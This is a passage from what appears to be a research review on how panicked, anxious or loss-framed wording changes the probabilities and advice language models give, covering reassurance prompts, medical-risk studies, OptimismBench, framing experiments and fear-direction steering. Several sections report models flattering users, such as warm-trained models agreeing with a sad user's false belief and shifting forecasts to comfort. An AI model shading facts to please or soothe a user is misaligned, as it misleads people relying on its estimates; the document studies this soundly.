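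Solving alignment would be good news, so a higher probability is more reassuring here. For a question about a disaster, the same instruction should lower the probability. This is a clear example of the reassurance effect, except that the prompt asked for reassurance. A frightened parent rarely asks for it explicitly, and the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o treats distress as a request for reassurance.

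The question is also very ambiguous, because people disagree about what it would mean to solve alignment. A model could therefore give a more comforting number by applying a weaker, unstated standard for "solved". Schoenegger and colleagues' questions were much less ambiguous, because each had a date and a source that would settle it. A cleaner test would ask for reassurance about a precisely defined event.

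After finding the most common answer for each version, the experimenter asked the question again several times in the same conversation, as anxious users may do. The probabilities drifted down if the prompt included the request for reassurance and up if it didn't. *LLM Alignment Experiment* suggests that the model treated the repetition as a sign that the user wanted a different answer. If so, a parent who keeps asking "are you sure?" could shift the number without expressing more fear or giving new information, and researchers should start a new conversation for every run.

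### Anxious patients

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) is the closest published test of whether anxious wording changes the numbers models give. Simulated patients asked what a word such as "rare", "possible" or "common" meant when it described a medical risk. Jackson and colleagues varied whether the patient sounded anxious and how severe the condition was, and sent 800 prompts each to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

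The models were less likely to give anxious patients a number. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of a reply without a number by 4.6, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave numbers most often, but left them out of 43% of its replies to anxious patients. The figure for calm patients was about 19% if half of its 800 prompts were anxious, as the margins of error imply. GPT-4o hardly ever gave a number, whether the patient was anxious or calm. Replies to anxious patients were also 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

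A frightened person who asks how likely something is may get a long, kind answer with no probability in it, which may matter more to them than a shift of a few points. Missing probabilities also complicate experiments on alarm. If a model gives numbers to most calm users but only some frightened ones, the two averages may come from different kinds of question, and comparing them could suggest an effect of tone where there is none or hide a real one.

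In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues therefore required a single number in every reply. They tested four models on ten words, and in 33 of the 40 combinations the number changed significantly with anxious wording or severity. Chance alone would produce about two such changes, so the numbers clearly depended on more than the word. But the count combines anxiety with severity, and they do not report whether the numbers went up or down, so it doesn't show whether anxious patients got more frightening numbers.

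The models were also interpreting a word rather than forecasting an event. A patient who asks what "rare" means wants to know what the doctor or the leaflet meant, which in everyday speech depends on context. In their calm answers, the models took "rare" to mean 4.2% on average, while European Commission guidelines for side effects define it as 0.01% to 0.1%. Even against the top of that range, the error is 3.8 in log-odds, more than twice the gap of 1.65 between calm and panicked answers in the example of the feverish child.

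Newer experiments also include frightened users, but they record the models' advice instead of probabilities. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on the cases of 67 real patients with an unruptured aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery that may burst. Each case had four versions with the same facts: a clinician's summary, a neutral account in the patient's own voice, and two copies of that account with an added sentence of anxiety, one about having treatment and the other about leaving the aneurysm alone.

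The alarmed framing here is the patient's fear of leaving the condition untreated, and it had no consistent effect on how often the models recommended treatment. Compared with the neutral patient, the number of cases in which the model recommended treatment rose from 29 to 32 with GPT-5.4, fell from 21 to 20 with Gemini and fell from 24 to 19 with Claude. Fear of treatment mainly increased the number of cases in which Claude declined to choose, from 4 to 13. Across all the comparisons, between 78% and 97% of definite recommendations stayed the same.

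When anxiety changed the recommendations, they moved away from the specialists' decision in 18 cases and towards it in 10. Stable recommendations are little evidence that the stated probabilities are stable too. A model could raise its estimate of the risk of rupture from 1% to 3% and still recommend waiting, because treatment has its own risks.

Other recent studies also don't measure how emotion in a prompt changes a stated probability. The anxious patients in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cite things they have read online, and the models reply with a ranked list of five diagnoses. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) rewrites patients' messages in an uncertain, anxious tone and compares the models' advice on how urgently to seek care. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) and *Sticks and Stones* add emotional sentences to questions with known answers and count how many the models get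 right. Atwell and colleagues do measure changes in the log-odds of stated probabilities, but they add an opinion to the prompt rather than emotion.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to give a model a panicked user's message about a real event and record the model's numerical forecast of that event. A researcher could build one from existing parts by adding panicked and calm messages that contain the same facts to ForecastBench questions about harmful events, then comparing the forecasts with each other and with what happened.

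### Where the numbers moved

Most of the large shifts in the four experiments from 2025 could come from models following instructions. The stated probability or risk label moved a lot when the prompt told the model what outlook to adopt, such as playing a hopeful contestant, being a confident doctor or reassuring a policy-maker. It moved little on average when a user only pleaded for a good forecast, and a character's danger in a hurricane made no clear difference. The sports-fan prompts are the best evidence of an effect beyond following instructions, because they described Taylor's loyalties without telling the model to be biased, though the model still had to answer as Taylor.

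The 30-point shift in the alignment test is a poor estimate of what a frightened parent would see, because the parent gives the model no role and no instruction to be gloomy or kind. The shift still shows how far the number can move when a model writes to comfort its reader. The parent could get a similar shift without asking for it if post-training has taught the model to treat distress as a request for comfort. Whether this happens is the main question these experiments leave open.

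These experiments also don't settle the direction of the effect. The football fans' dread of a defeat lowered the stated probability of that defeat, and a request for reassurance led to a more optimistic view of the future, but the negative instruction to the eye doctor produced more false alarms. Even taken at face value, these results don't show whether panic would raise or lower the stated chance that a child's fever is an emergency.

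Newer models have superseded every model in the four experiments, and the results may not apply to the newer ones. Extended reasoning, which is now common, did not reliably prevent these effects in the older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, yet its answers still moved more than ten points in each direction when Taylor felt hopeful. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini both mislabelled more infants under the negative instruction than under the neutral one.

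## Experiments that reword the outcome: asking about failure instead of success

A parent can ask a model for the chance that a child's fever is an emergency, or for the chance that it is not. Frightened people probably ask the first question more often. If models overstate the probability of whichever outcome a question names, they will get higher estimates of danger even if their emotional tone has no effect on the model.

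The effect of asking about failure instead of success is easier to test than the effect of an emotional prompt, because the probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100%. If a model's two answers don't, a researcher can tell there is an error without knowing how the event turned out.

### Complement pairs and support theory

A *complement pair* is two questions about the same event, one asking for the chance that it happens and the other for the chance that it doesn't. If the answers don't add up to 100%, at least one is wrong, but the pair doesn't show which. Even if they do add up to 100%, both can be badly wrong.

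Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe a mechanism that could produce such errors. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about the weather and politics of 2025, and found that the answers broke the rules of probability much as people's answers do. They suggest that the models, like people, may combine each estimate with a prior expectation. If that prior is centred on 50%, the average answer is

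answer = w × estimate + (1 − w) × 50%

where w is the weight on the model's own estimate. With w at 0.8, an estimate of 1% becomes 10.8% and an estimate of 99% becomes 89.2%. The small risk is now more than ten times too high, but the two answers still add up to 100%. A complement pair can only detect errors that depend on which outcome the question names.

Psychologists have a theory of how descriptions affect such judgements. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

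P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the supports. Swapping A and B gives P(B, A), and the two always add up to 1. According to the theory, then, people's answers to a simple complement pair should be consistent, and Tversky and Koehler report that they are.

*Unpacking* an event, which means listing the ways it could happen, does change people's answers. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Others judged the parts separately, giving 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

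Unpacking is a plausible cause of higher probabilities in answers to alarmed messages. Suppose "an emergency" has a support of 1 and "no emergency" a support of 99, so the judged probability is 1%. If the parent writes "meningitis, sepsis or some other emergency" and the list doubles the support for an emergency, the probability rises to about 2%. If the two supports had been equal, the same doubling would have raised it from 50% to 67%. Both increases are ln 2, or 0.69, in log-odds, because the theory makes the odds equal to the ratio of the supports. Researchers could not detect this error by reversing the question, since the answers to the detailed question and its opposite would still add up to 100%. They would have to compare the answers to the detailed and short descriptions.

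Models do not follow the theory closely. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked two models about 480 pairs, each made up of a statement about short texts and its negation, for example that one sentence does or does not contradict another. The probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, wrote in its answers added up to 105% per pair on average. Its token probabilities for the same questions added up to 74%, and in 196 pairs they favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. The other model, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text, and its totals also averaged 105%. None of the questions named a good or bad outcome, so a total above 100% need not come from hope or fear.

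Li and colleagues found no unpacking effect when they replaced "not X" with a list of the two other possible labels, but abstract labels are a weak test of how a list of frightening illnesses might affect a model's answers. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary outcomes summed to almost exactly 100%, so the inconsistency does not always appear.

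No rule of probability requires the numbers a model attaches to opposite words such as "likely" and "unlikely" to add up to 100%, because an event with a 50% chance is neither likely nor unlikely. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares these numbers across 19 models but treats totals other than 100% as inconsistencies.

### The results of OptimismBench

OptimismBench is the largest test of complement pairs with good and bad outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 scenarios about study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a clothing shop owner who has never run an online store is thinking of opening one. The model gives the probability that the online store becomes profitable and, separately, the probability that it does not. Each of 16 models answered every question five to ten times.

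The score, which Cho and Koshiyama call *Skew*, is the amount by which the two answers exceed 100:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The paper calls a model with a positive Skew optimistic and one with a negative Skew pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive Skew.

| Skew | Models |
|---|---|
| +10 or more | GLM-4.7-flash (+16.6), Llama 3.3 70B (+13.1), GPT-5.4-mini (+13.1), Mistral Large (+12.2), Qwen3-235B (+11.2), DeepSeek-V3.2 (+10.3), GPT-5.4 (+10.0) |
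| Between 0 and +10 | Qwen3-Next-80B (+9.6), Mistral Small (+9.6), GPT-OSS-120B (+6.3), Claude Haiku 4.5 (+6.1), Gemini Flash 3 (+5.1), GLM-4.5-Air (+5.0), Gemini Pro 3.1 (+4.2) |
| Below 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) |

Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these scores, and the way English uses "not" doesn't explain the pattern either. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian, the differences between models were almost five times as large as those between languages. Claude Sonnet had a negative Skew in all six languages, and GLM-4.7-flash had a high positive one.

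One step in building the benchmark may have lowered the scores. Cho and Koshiyama flagged scenarios where the sum of the two answers missed 100 by more than 20 points on average across models, and reviewed them for unbalanced wording. This is a sensible way to catch badly written questions, but it also singles out the questions with the strongest effects.

### Why a high Skew is not optimism

The formula treats the two answers alike, so a model that gives success 80% and failure 40% has the same Skew, +20, as one that gives success 40% and failure 80%. A model that answers 90% for success and 10% for failure in every scenario, however bad the facts, has a Skew of zero. Cho and Koshiyama introduce the problem with the example of a startup that a model gives a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Their formula gives −15, which classes the model as pessimistic, though few founders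 would consider a 15% chance of failure pessimistic.

Skew measures whether a model overstates the probability of the outcome named in the question. A model that tends to agree with whatever the question suggests would also get a positive Skew, because agreement would raise both answers and the formula adds them. This conflicts with Cho and Koshiyama's claim that the paired design separates the bias they study from such a tendency.

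The same data can also give a better measure of optimism. Each pair contains two estimates of the chance of success, the direct answer and 100% minus the answer about failure. Averaging them cancels the effect of which outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama report average answers to both questions for six models, and the table shows the average of the two estimates for each model.

| Model | Success, when asked about success | Failure, when asked about failure | Skew | Average chance of success |
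|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

The six averages are within about five points of each other. The benchmark classes Claude Sonnet as a pessimist and Claude Haiku and Gemini Pro as optimists, but Sonnet gives success a slightly higher chance than either. These differences are too small to rank the three models, and they don't support dividing them into optimists and pessimists.

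These scenarios cannot show whether any of the six is too hopeful, because they are invented and have no outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama describe Claude Sonnet's answers about failure as near-accurate because they average close to 50%. But 50% is only the middle of the scale, and nobody knows how often such shops or students fail.

Skew is directly relevant to alarm because an alarmed question usually names the bad outcome. When asked about success, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 54.2%, which implies a 45.8% chance of failure. When asked about failure, it gave 55.5%, almost ten points more. The framing gap calculated from these averages is about 0.39 in log-odds. Claude Sonnet shifted in the opposite direction, from an implied 56.6% chance of failure when asked about success to 48.9% when asked about failure, a gap of about −0.31. A worried person who asks "will this fail?" would tend to get a higher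 chance of failure from most of the 16 models than a hopeful person who asks about success, but a lower one from Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet.

These gaps are much smaller than the 1.65 in the example of the feverish child, and they come from calm questions with modest stakes. The health scenarios are about habits such as regular exercise and cutting down on soda. The models were also told to ignore whether an outcome would be good or bad, an instruction an ordinary user wouldn't give. In a real conversation about danger, the effect could be larger, or it could differ in kind because the model may also try to comfort the user.

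Comforting answers would be hard to see in Skew, because a model that reassures people raises its probability of success and lowers its probability of failure, and the total stays the same when the two changes are equal. Cho and Koshiyama looked for sycophancy by changing the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend", which moved the results by less than two points. But none of these versions told the model what the user hoped or believed, so a sycophantic model would have had nothing to agree with.

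### Raw models and their chat versions

To find out whether post-training causes the inconsistency, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven raw models with the chat versions made from them.

| Family | Pairs | Skew of raw models | Skew of chat versions | Change within each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −21.4 to +9.0 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +7.3 to +21.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
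| Gemma | 1 | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training can change how much a model overstates the named outcome, and sometimes it makes the model more consistent. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to almost exactly zero. But the smallest Qwen model went from −12.4 to −21.4, so post-training did not make every Qwen model more consistent.

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that each company's post-training determines the direction of the change. Most of the individual changes are too large to be noise, but the evidence for this general claim is weaker. If each pair were equally likely to move up or down, all five Qwen pairs would move the same way one time in 16, and all four Llama pairs one time in eight. The models within a family also share training methods and data, so they aren't independent tests.

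Raw models are also hard to test because they have not learned to follow instructions. The two largest raw Llama models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time, and the raw Mistral model 11% of the time. Some of the change may come from learning what kind of answer the question requires.

### Evidence, base rates and a warning

A model should change its answer when it gets new evidence. Most of the sentences that Cho and Koshiyama added to their scenarios contain evidence, so they test whether models do this. In one scenario, the encouraging sentence is that a startup has kept several customers over multiple contracts, and the discouraging one is that its expenses are growing almost as fast as its revenue. Encouraging sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and discouraging ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The total difference between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4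 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

The result is mildly encouraging as a test of how models respond to evidence, because a sentence with real information changed their answers more than twice as much as naming the opposite outcome did. But nobody knows how much these sentences should change a forecast, so the models may still have reacted too much or too little.

In a longer test with less encouraging results, Cho and Koshiyama gave models scenarios whose evidence grew stronger over four steps, so the probability should have moved steadily in one direction. In English, five models' answers moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. Across ten languages and three models, the rate ranged from 26% to 47%. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of these reversals, since a small step in the evidence changes the right answer by only a few points. The same models rarely made the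 simpler mistake of giving two events together a higher probability than one of them alone.

The inconsistency disappeared when the prompt stated the probability or gave enough information to calculate it. The average Skew was zero on 15 questions of this kind, which included the chance that a fair die lands above 4 and the chance that an investor who funds 10% of applicants funds this one. As in the urn and hurricane experiments by Yongsatianchot and Marsella, the model only had to copy a number or do a simple calculation.

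Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, or by 3.6 points before rounding. They compare this fall with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. The comparison is unsound because the mean estimate and Skew are different measures. If the mean covered equal numbers of questions about success and failure, a fall of 3.6 points would reduce Skew by about seven points.

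The warning also targeted the wrong problem. A model that followed it would lower its answers about success and raise its answers about failure, which could leave Skew unchanged. A better test would warn the model that it tends to overstate the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions.

### When the prompt already gives the probability

Even when the prompt states the probability, wording can affect how a model uses it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. For example, a user considering a treatment writes either that there is a 60% chance it will lead to a positive health outcome or that there is a 40% chance it will not. The model answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rates the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

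Changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. The loss wording mostly moved models from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain", and these shifts made up 92% of the changes. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive, with 63% of its recommendations changing, compared with 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Noise explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time, while answers to differently worded prompts disagreed 34% of the time.

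The loss wording also raised the risk rating, by 0.285 on average. The increase was 0.535 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%, possibly because the loss wording includes the striking phrase "80% chance that it will not" in the first case but mentions only a 20% chance of failure in the second.

Some change in the advice is defensible. As Sher and McKenzie argued about people, a speaker's choice of wording can carry information, and someone who writes about the chance of failure may be more worried about failing. A good adviser might recommend more caution to that person. A change in the risk rating is harder to justify, because the prompt gives the probability and the user's worry doesn't affect whether the treatment works.

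Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both this experiment and OptimismBench, with opposite results. It gave a lower chance of failure when a question named failure, but rated an action 0.195 riskier when the prompt stated the chance of failure. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model's stated probabilities are a poor guide to how wording will affect its advice.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a remedy on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 of the scenarios. They rewrote every prompt to state both a 60% chance that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it will not. For comparison, they also kept the original wording but told the model to work out both probabilities and ignore how the user had phrased them.

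| Prompt | Recommendations that changed | Average increase in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| Instruction to ignore the phrasing | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities in the prompt | 6.7% | −0.010 |

The rewriting worked almost perfectly because it made the two prompts identical, with both probabilities given in the same sentence. The remaining 6.7% is about what the models produce when they answer the same prompt twice. The models did not become less sensitive to wording. An application that can rewrite its users' messages could still use this method, but only when the message contains a probability.

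A user who wants the model to supply the probability can similarly ask for the chances of both outcomes in one reply and require them to add up to 100%. This makes the two numbers consistent but does not ensure that either is right, and a frightened user's message could still shift both.

### Gains, losses and gambles

Loss wording does not always make models more cautious. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The safe option saves 200 for certain, while the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The loss version describes the same safe option as 400 certain deaths.

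All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording. The drop was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 97% under gain wording to 70% under loss wording, and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, from 84% to 5%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 100% to 38%.

Models may avoid whichever option the wording makes look bad. That would explain both this result and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which loss wording led to more warnings against acting. In that experiment, the loss wording drew attention to the possible failure of the action, whereas in the outbreak scenario it describes the safe option by the number of people certain to die, which makes the gamble look better. Alarmed wording could therefore make a model's advice more or less cautious, depending on which option the user describes in frightening terms.

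Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four cards with further details before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's difference fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the new details counted against the gamble, and some cards restated the outcomes in the opposite wording, much like a prompt that gives both probabilities. The reductions are therefore not clear evidence that information protects models from framing.

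Mentioning death explicitly may have its own effect. With cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak with certain deaths, where the rates fell to 73% and 66%. But this scenario closely resembles a famous problem from psychology textbooks, so the models may have been reproducing the usual human answer.

For comparison, 198 students at Penn State University answered the four original scenarios. When they had read no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The difference, 19 points when calculated from unrounded percentages, is smaller than that of any model without cards. However, the students always saw the two gain scenarios first, and these covered different topics from the loss scenarios, so the difference may come partly from topic or fatigue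 and isn't good evidence that people are less sensitive to wording than models.

None of the six models reasoned at length before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite an experiment by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording in risky choices. However, reasoning does not seem to remove sensitivity to wording when models give advice, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason and each changed about a third of its recommendations in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

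### Patients who expect a treatment to work or fail

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to what worried people type. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials of a treatment, along with a patient's question about it. In the positive version the patient asked whether the treatment works or is safe, and in the negative version whether it does not work or is dangerous. Some versions also mentioned an opinion, such as a friend's report that the treatment worked great or didn't work. Another model then classified whether each answer described the trial results as showing a higher medical outcome with the treatment, a lower one, no difference or an uncertain effect.

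Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. Changing the wording therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to the 24 that occurred without it. This extra disagreement is an error, because the trial results were the same in both versions and a friend's experience cannot change what a trial found.

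The effect is small, and its cause is uncertain. Negative questions such as "How ineffective is this treatment?" might confuse models and make their answers more varied, which would lower agreement even if the models did not lean towards the patient's view. Yun and colleagues did not compare two answers to the same negative question, which would have shown how much such answers vary. Their measure also records only whether two conclusions agree, so it can't show whether negative questions produced more negative conclusions.

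The difference was larger in conversations of four messages, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. In the negative version, the patient first asks how ineffective the treatment is, then reports a friend's bad experience and negative testimonials, and then writes "that's dangerous right?" The last message thanks the model for advising against the treatment, whether or not it did. These messages pressure the model as well as naming a bad outcome, so sycophancy may explain much of the increase. The difference grew over the conversation for most models, which is a reason to test more than the first reply to a worried user.

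## Effects of emotion on other answers and inside the model

Most experiments on emotion and language models record outcomes such as whether an answer is correct, whether it agrees with the user or which safety label the model picks, rather than probabilities. We can learn little about small risks from these results, because an answer can stay the same while the probability behind it changes.

### Frightened sentences before ordinary questions

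In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, GPT-4o wrote a short emotional sentence to go before each test question. For example, a question about saving for a holiday began with "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" On grade-school maths problems, adding a fearful sentence changed the accuracy of four models by between +0.1 and −1.3 percentage points. When the researchers also paraphrased the problem, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, so the wording of the problem mattered more than the fear.

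Accuracy on medical exam questions also stayed close to the baseline, even when the user was "extremely afraid". Sentences written by graduate students had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Emotion made a larger difference on questions about social situations, but it helped some models and hurt others.

Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's probabilities change a lot. Suppose a model picks the likelier of two answers, and alarm raises the log-odds of one of them by 1.65. This turns 1% into 5% and 60% into 89%, but the model's choice changes only if that answer started between 16% and 50%. Stable accuracy is therefore some evidence against large shifts on close questions, but almost none against shifts in small risks. The fear was also unusual because GPT-4o was instructed to express the user's feelings about the assistant solving the problem, whereas a frightened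 parent is afraid of what may happen to the child.

The same researchers also trained a small network to choose one of the six emotional sentences for each question, based on which emotions had led to correct answers on similar questions. On all five benchmarks they tried, it did at least as well as the average result from using one emotion for every question, so the choice of sentence probably affects some answers in a predictable way. But the network chose only among emotional sentences, and choosing among six unemotional ones might have worked as well.

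In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) asked six models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, questions that had no answer. One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The unbiased reply was that there was not enough information. Before the questions, the models read a roughly 100-word text, about either something that made an AI model anxious or a neutral fact, or they read no text.

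In an experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, anxious texts roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer compared with no text, but so did neutral texts. Bias was slightly higher after texts that raised a model's score on an anxiety questionnaire more, and this small link is the main evidence for the paper's title. The link did not appear in GPT-4 or Claude 1, and GPT-4's training data had included the bias test. Comparing anxious texts only with bare questions would have made anxiety seem to cause an effect that any added text could produce, so an experiment on alarmed forecasts needs a calm version of about the same length. The biased answers also suggest unjustified confidence, because the models named a person without evidence, but they do not show whether anxiety would raise or lower the probability a model states for a bad event.

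Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* that traumatic stories raised the anxiety GPT-4 reported about itself. Mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to its original level. This suggests that an unrelated frightening story can influence later answers, as the imitation mechanism predicts. But the model had to describe a feeling to answer the anxiety questionnaire, and a fearful description is an obvious continuation of a fearful story. A much harder test would be whether such stories change the model's forecasts of unrelated events.

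### Agreement with sceptical and sad users

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, reports that GPT-4 tends to answer negative messages in a neutral or positive way. The experiment used 52 questions, each written in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. The negative versions express doubt rather than fear, as in "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" GPT-4 answered each version once and then rated whether its own answer took a positive, negative or neutral position.

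The results support the claim only weakly, because the paper's figures conflict. Its table implies that 6 of the 52 answers to negative wording were negative, the same number as for neutral wording, which would mean that the user's negativity did not make GPT-4's answers negative more often. The text gives 14, which would mean that GPT-4 partly followed the user's negativity. Only 14 fits the total of 21 negative answers in the whole experiment. The ratings are also ambiguous, because a "positive" answer to the question about coffee could mean that coffee helps or that the user is right to doubt it.

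Confident wording had the clearest effect. When the user called a claim obvious and asked "isn't it?", positive answers rose from 8 to 26 out of 52. This looks like sycophancy, which could raise a stated probability even when the user is calm.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers rewrote chatbots' replies in real conversations with people to make them warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals.

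The difference in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down wrote that they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model agreed. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct replies, and their error rates stayed about the same or fell. Training on new replies therefore doesn't by itself explain the warm models' extra errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

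These results make it plausible that a model trained to be kind would change its forecast for a frightened user. They don't show whether the forecast would become more alarming or more reassuring, because an error rate includes both false alarms and false reassurance. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test fear, and their results for sadness may not apply to it, since anger, which is also unpleasant, had no such effect.

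The warm models did about as well as the originals on grade-school maths, so a model can become less accurate with sad users without getting worse at maths. This is another reason not to read much into the stable maths scores in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*.

### Steering a model's activations

Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly and leave the prompt alone. As a model processes text or images, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's *activations*. To find a direction that corresponds to fear, researchers run the model on frightening and neutral material, average the activations for each kind and subtract the neutral average from the frightening one. The result, v, is a list of the same length. *Steering* then means adding a multiple of v to the activations h while the model works on another task:

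h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards its representation of fear, and a negative α pushes it away. At α = 0.5, the push is half the average difference between frightening and neutral material.

Panic in a user's message may be evidence about the event, so a model may be right to change its estimate in response. Steering avoids this problem by changing the model's activations while the prompt stays the same. The model receives no new information about the event, so it has no good reason to change its estimate. But steering is artificial, and a frightened message may affect the activations less or differently. Steering can therefore show that a representation of fear can change an answer, but not how much a user's fear does so in practice.

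### A fear direction and unsafe buildings

Zhou steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images, to make it readier to declare buildings unsafe after an earthquake. The fear direction used for steering came from photographs that people had labelled with the emotion of the scene. Zhou first removed pictures of disasters, damaged buildings and similar subjects, so that the direction would not simply detect rubble. This excluded 45% of the fearful pictures.

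Zhou calculated the direction from 211 fearful and 211 neutral pictures and tested it on other pictures. With α at 0.5, the share of pictures that the model labelled fearful rose by 46 percentage points. A random direction of the same size raised it by 9 points. Zhou then fixed the direction and its strength before using them on buildings.

The model first wrote a damage report from photographs of each building, then read that report together with similar past cases and a set of safety rules. It then assigned probabilities to three labels: green for buildings people can enter, yellow for restricted use and red for unsafe. Its verdict was the label with the highest probability. Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. The false-alarm counts below are calculated from Zhou's totals.

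| Condition | Unsafe buildings labelled unsafe (of 37) | Other buildings labelled unsafe (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 (27.0%) | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 (75.7%) | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | +2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 (32.4%) | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 |

The last two columns come from *signal detection theory*, which separates how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily the observer raises an alarm. Let H be the share of unsafe buildings labelled unsafe, and F the share of other buildings labelled unsafe. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity* is

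d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the *criterion* is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An inspector who flags 84% of unsafe buildings and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague who flags 98% of unsafe buildings and 50% of safe ones also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −1. They tell safe and unsafe buildings apart equally well, but the colleague needs less evidence to flag a building.

Adding the fear direction lowered c by 1.515 and did not improve d′. The model caught 18 more unsafe buildings but also raised ten false alarms, up from none. The increase in detection was far too large to be due to chance. Neither the random direction nor a happiness direction of matching strength had a significant effect on detection. With the happiness direction, the model caught one more unsafe building than without steering.

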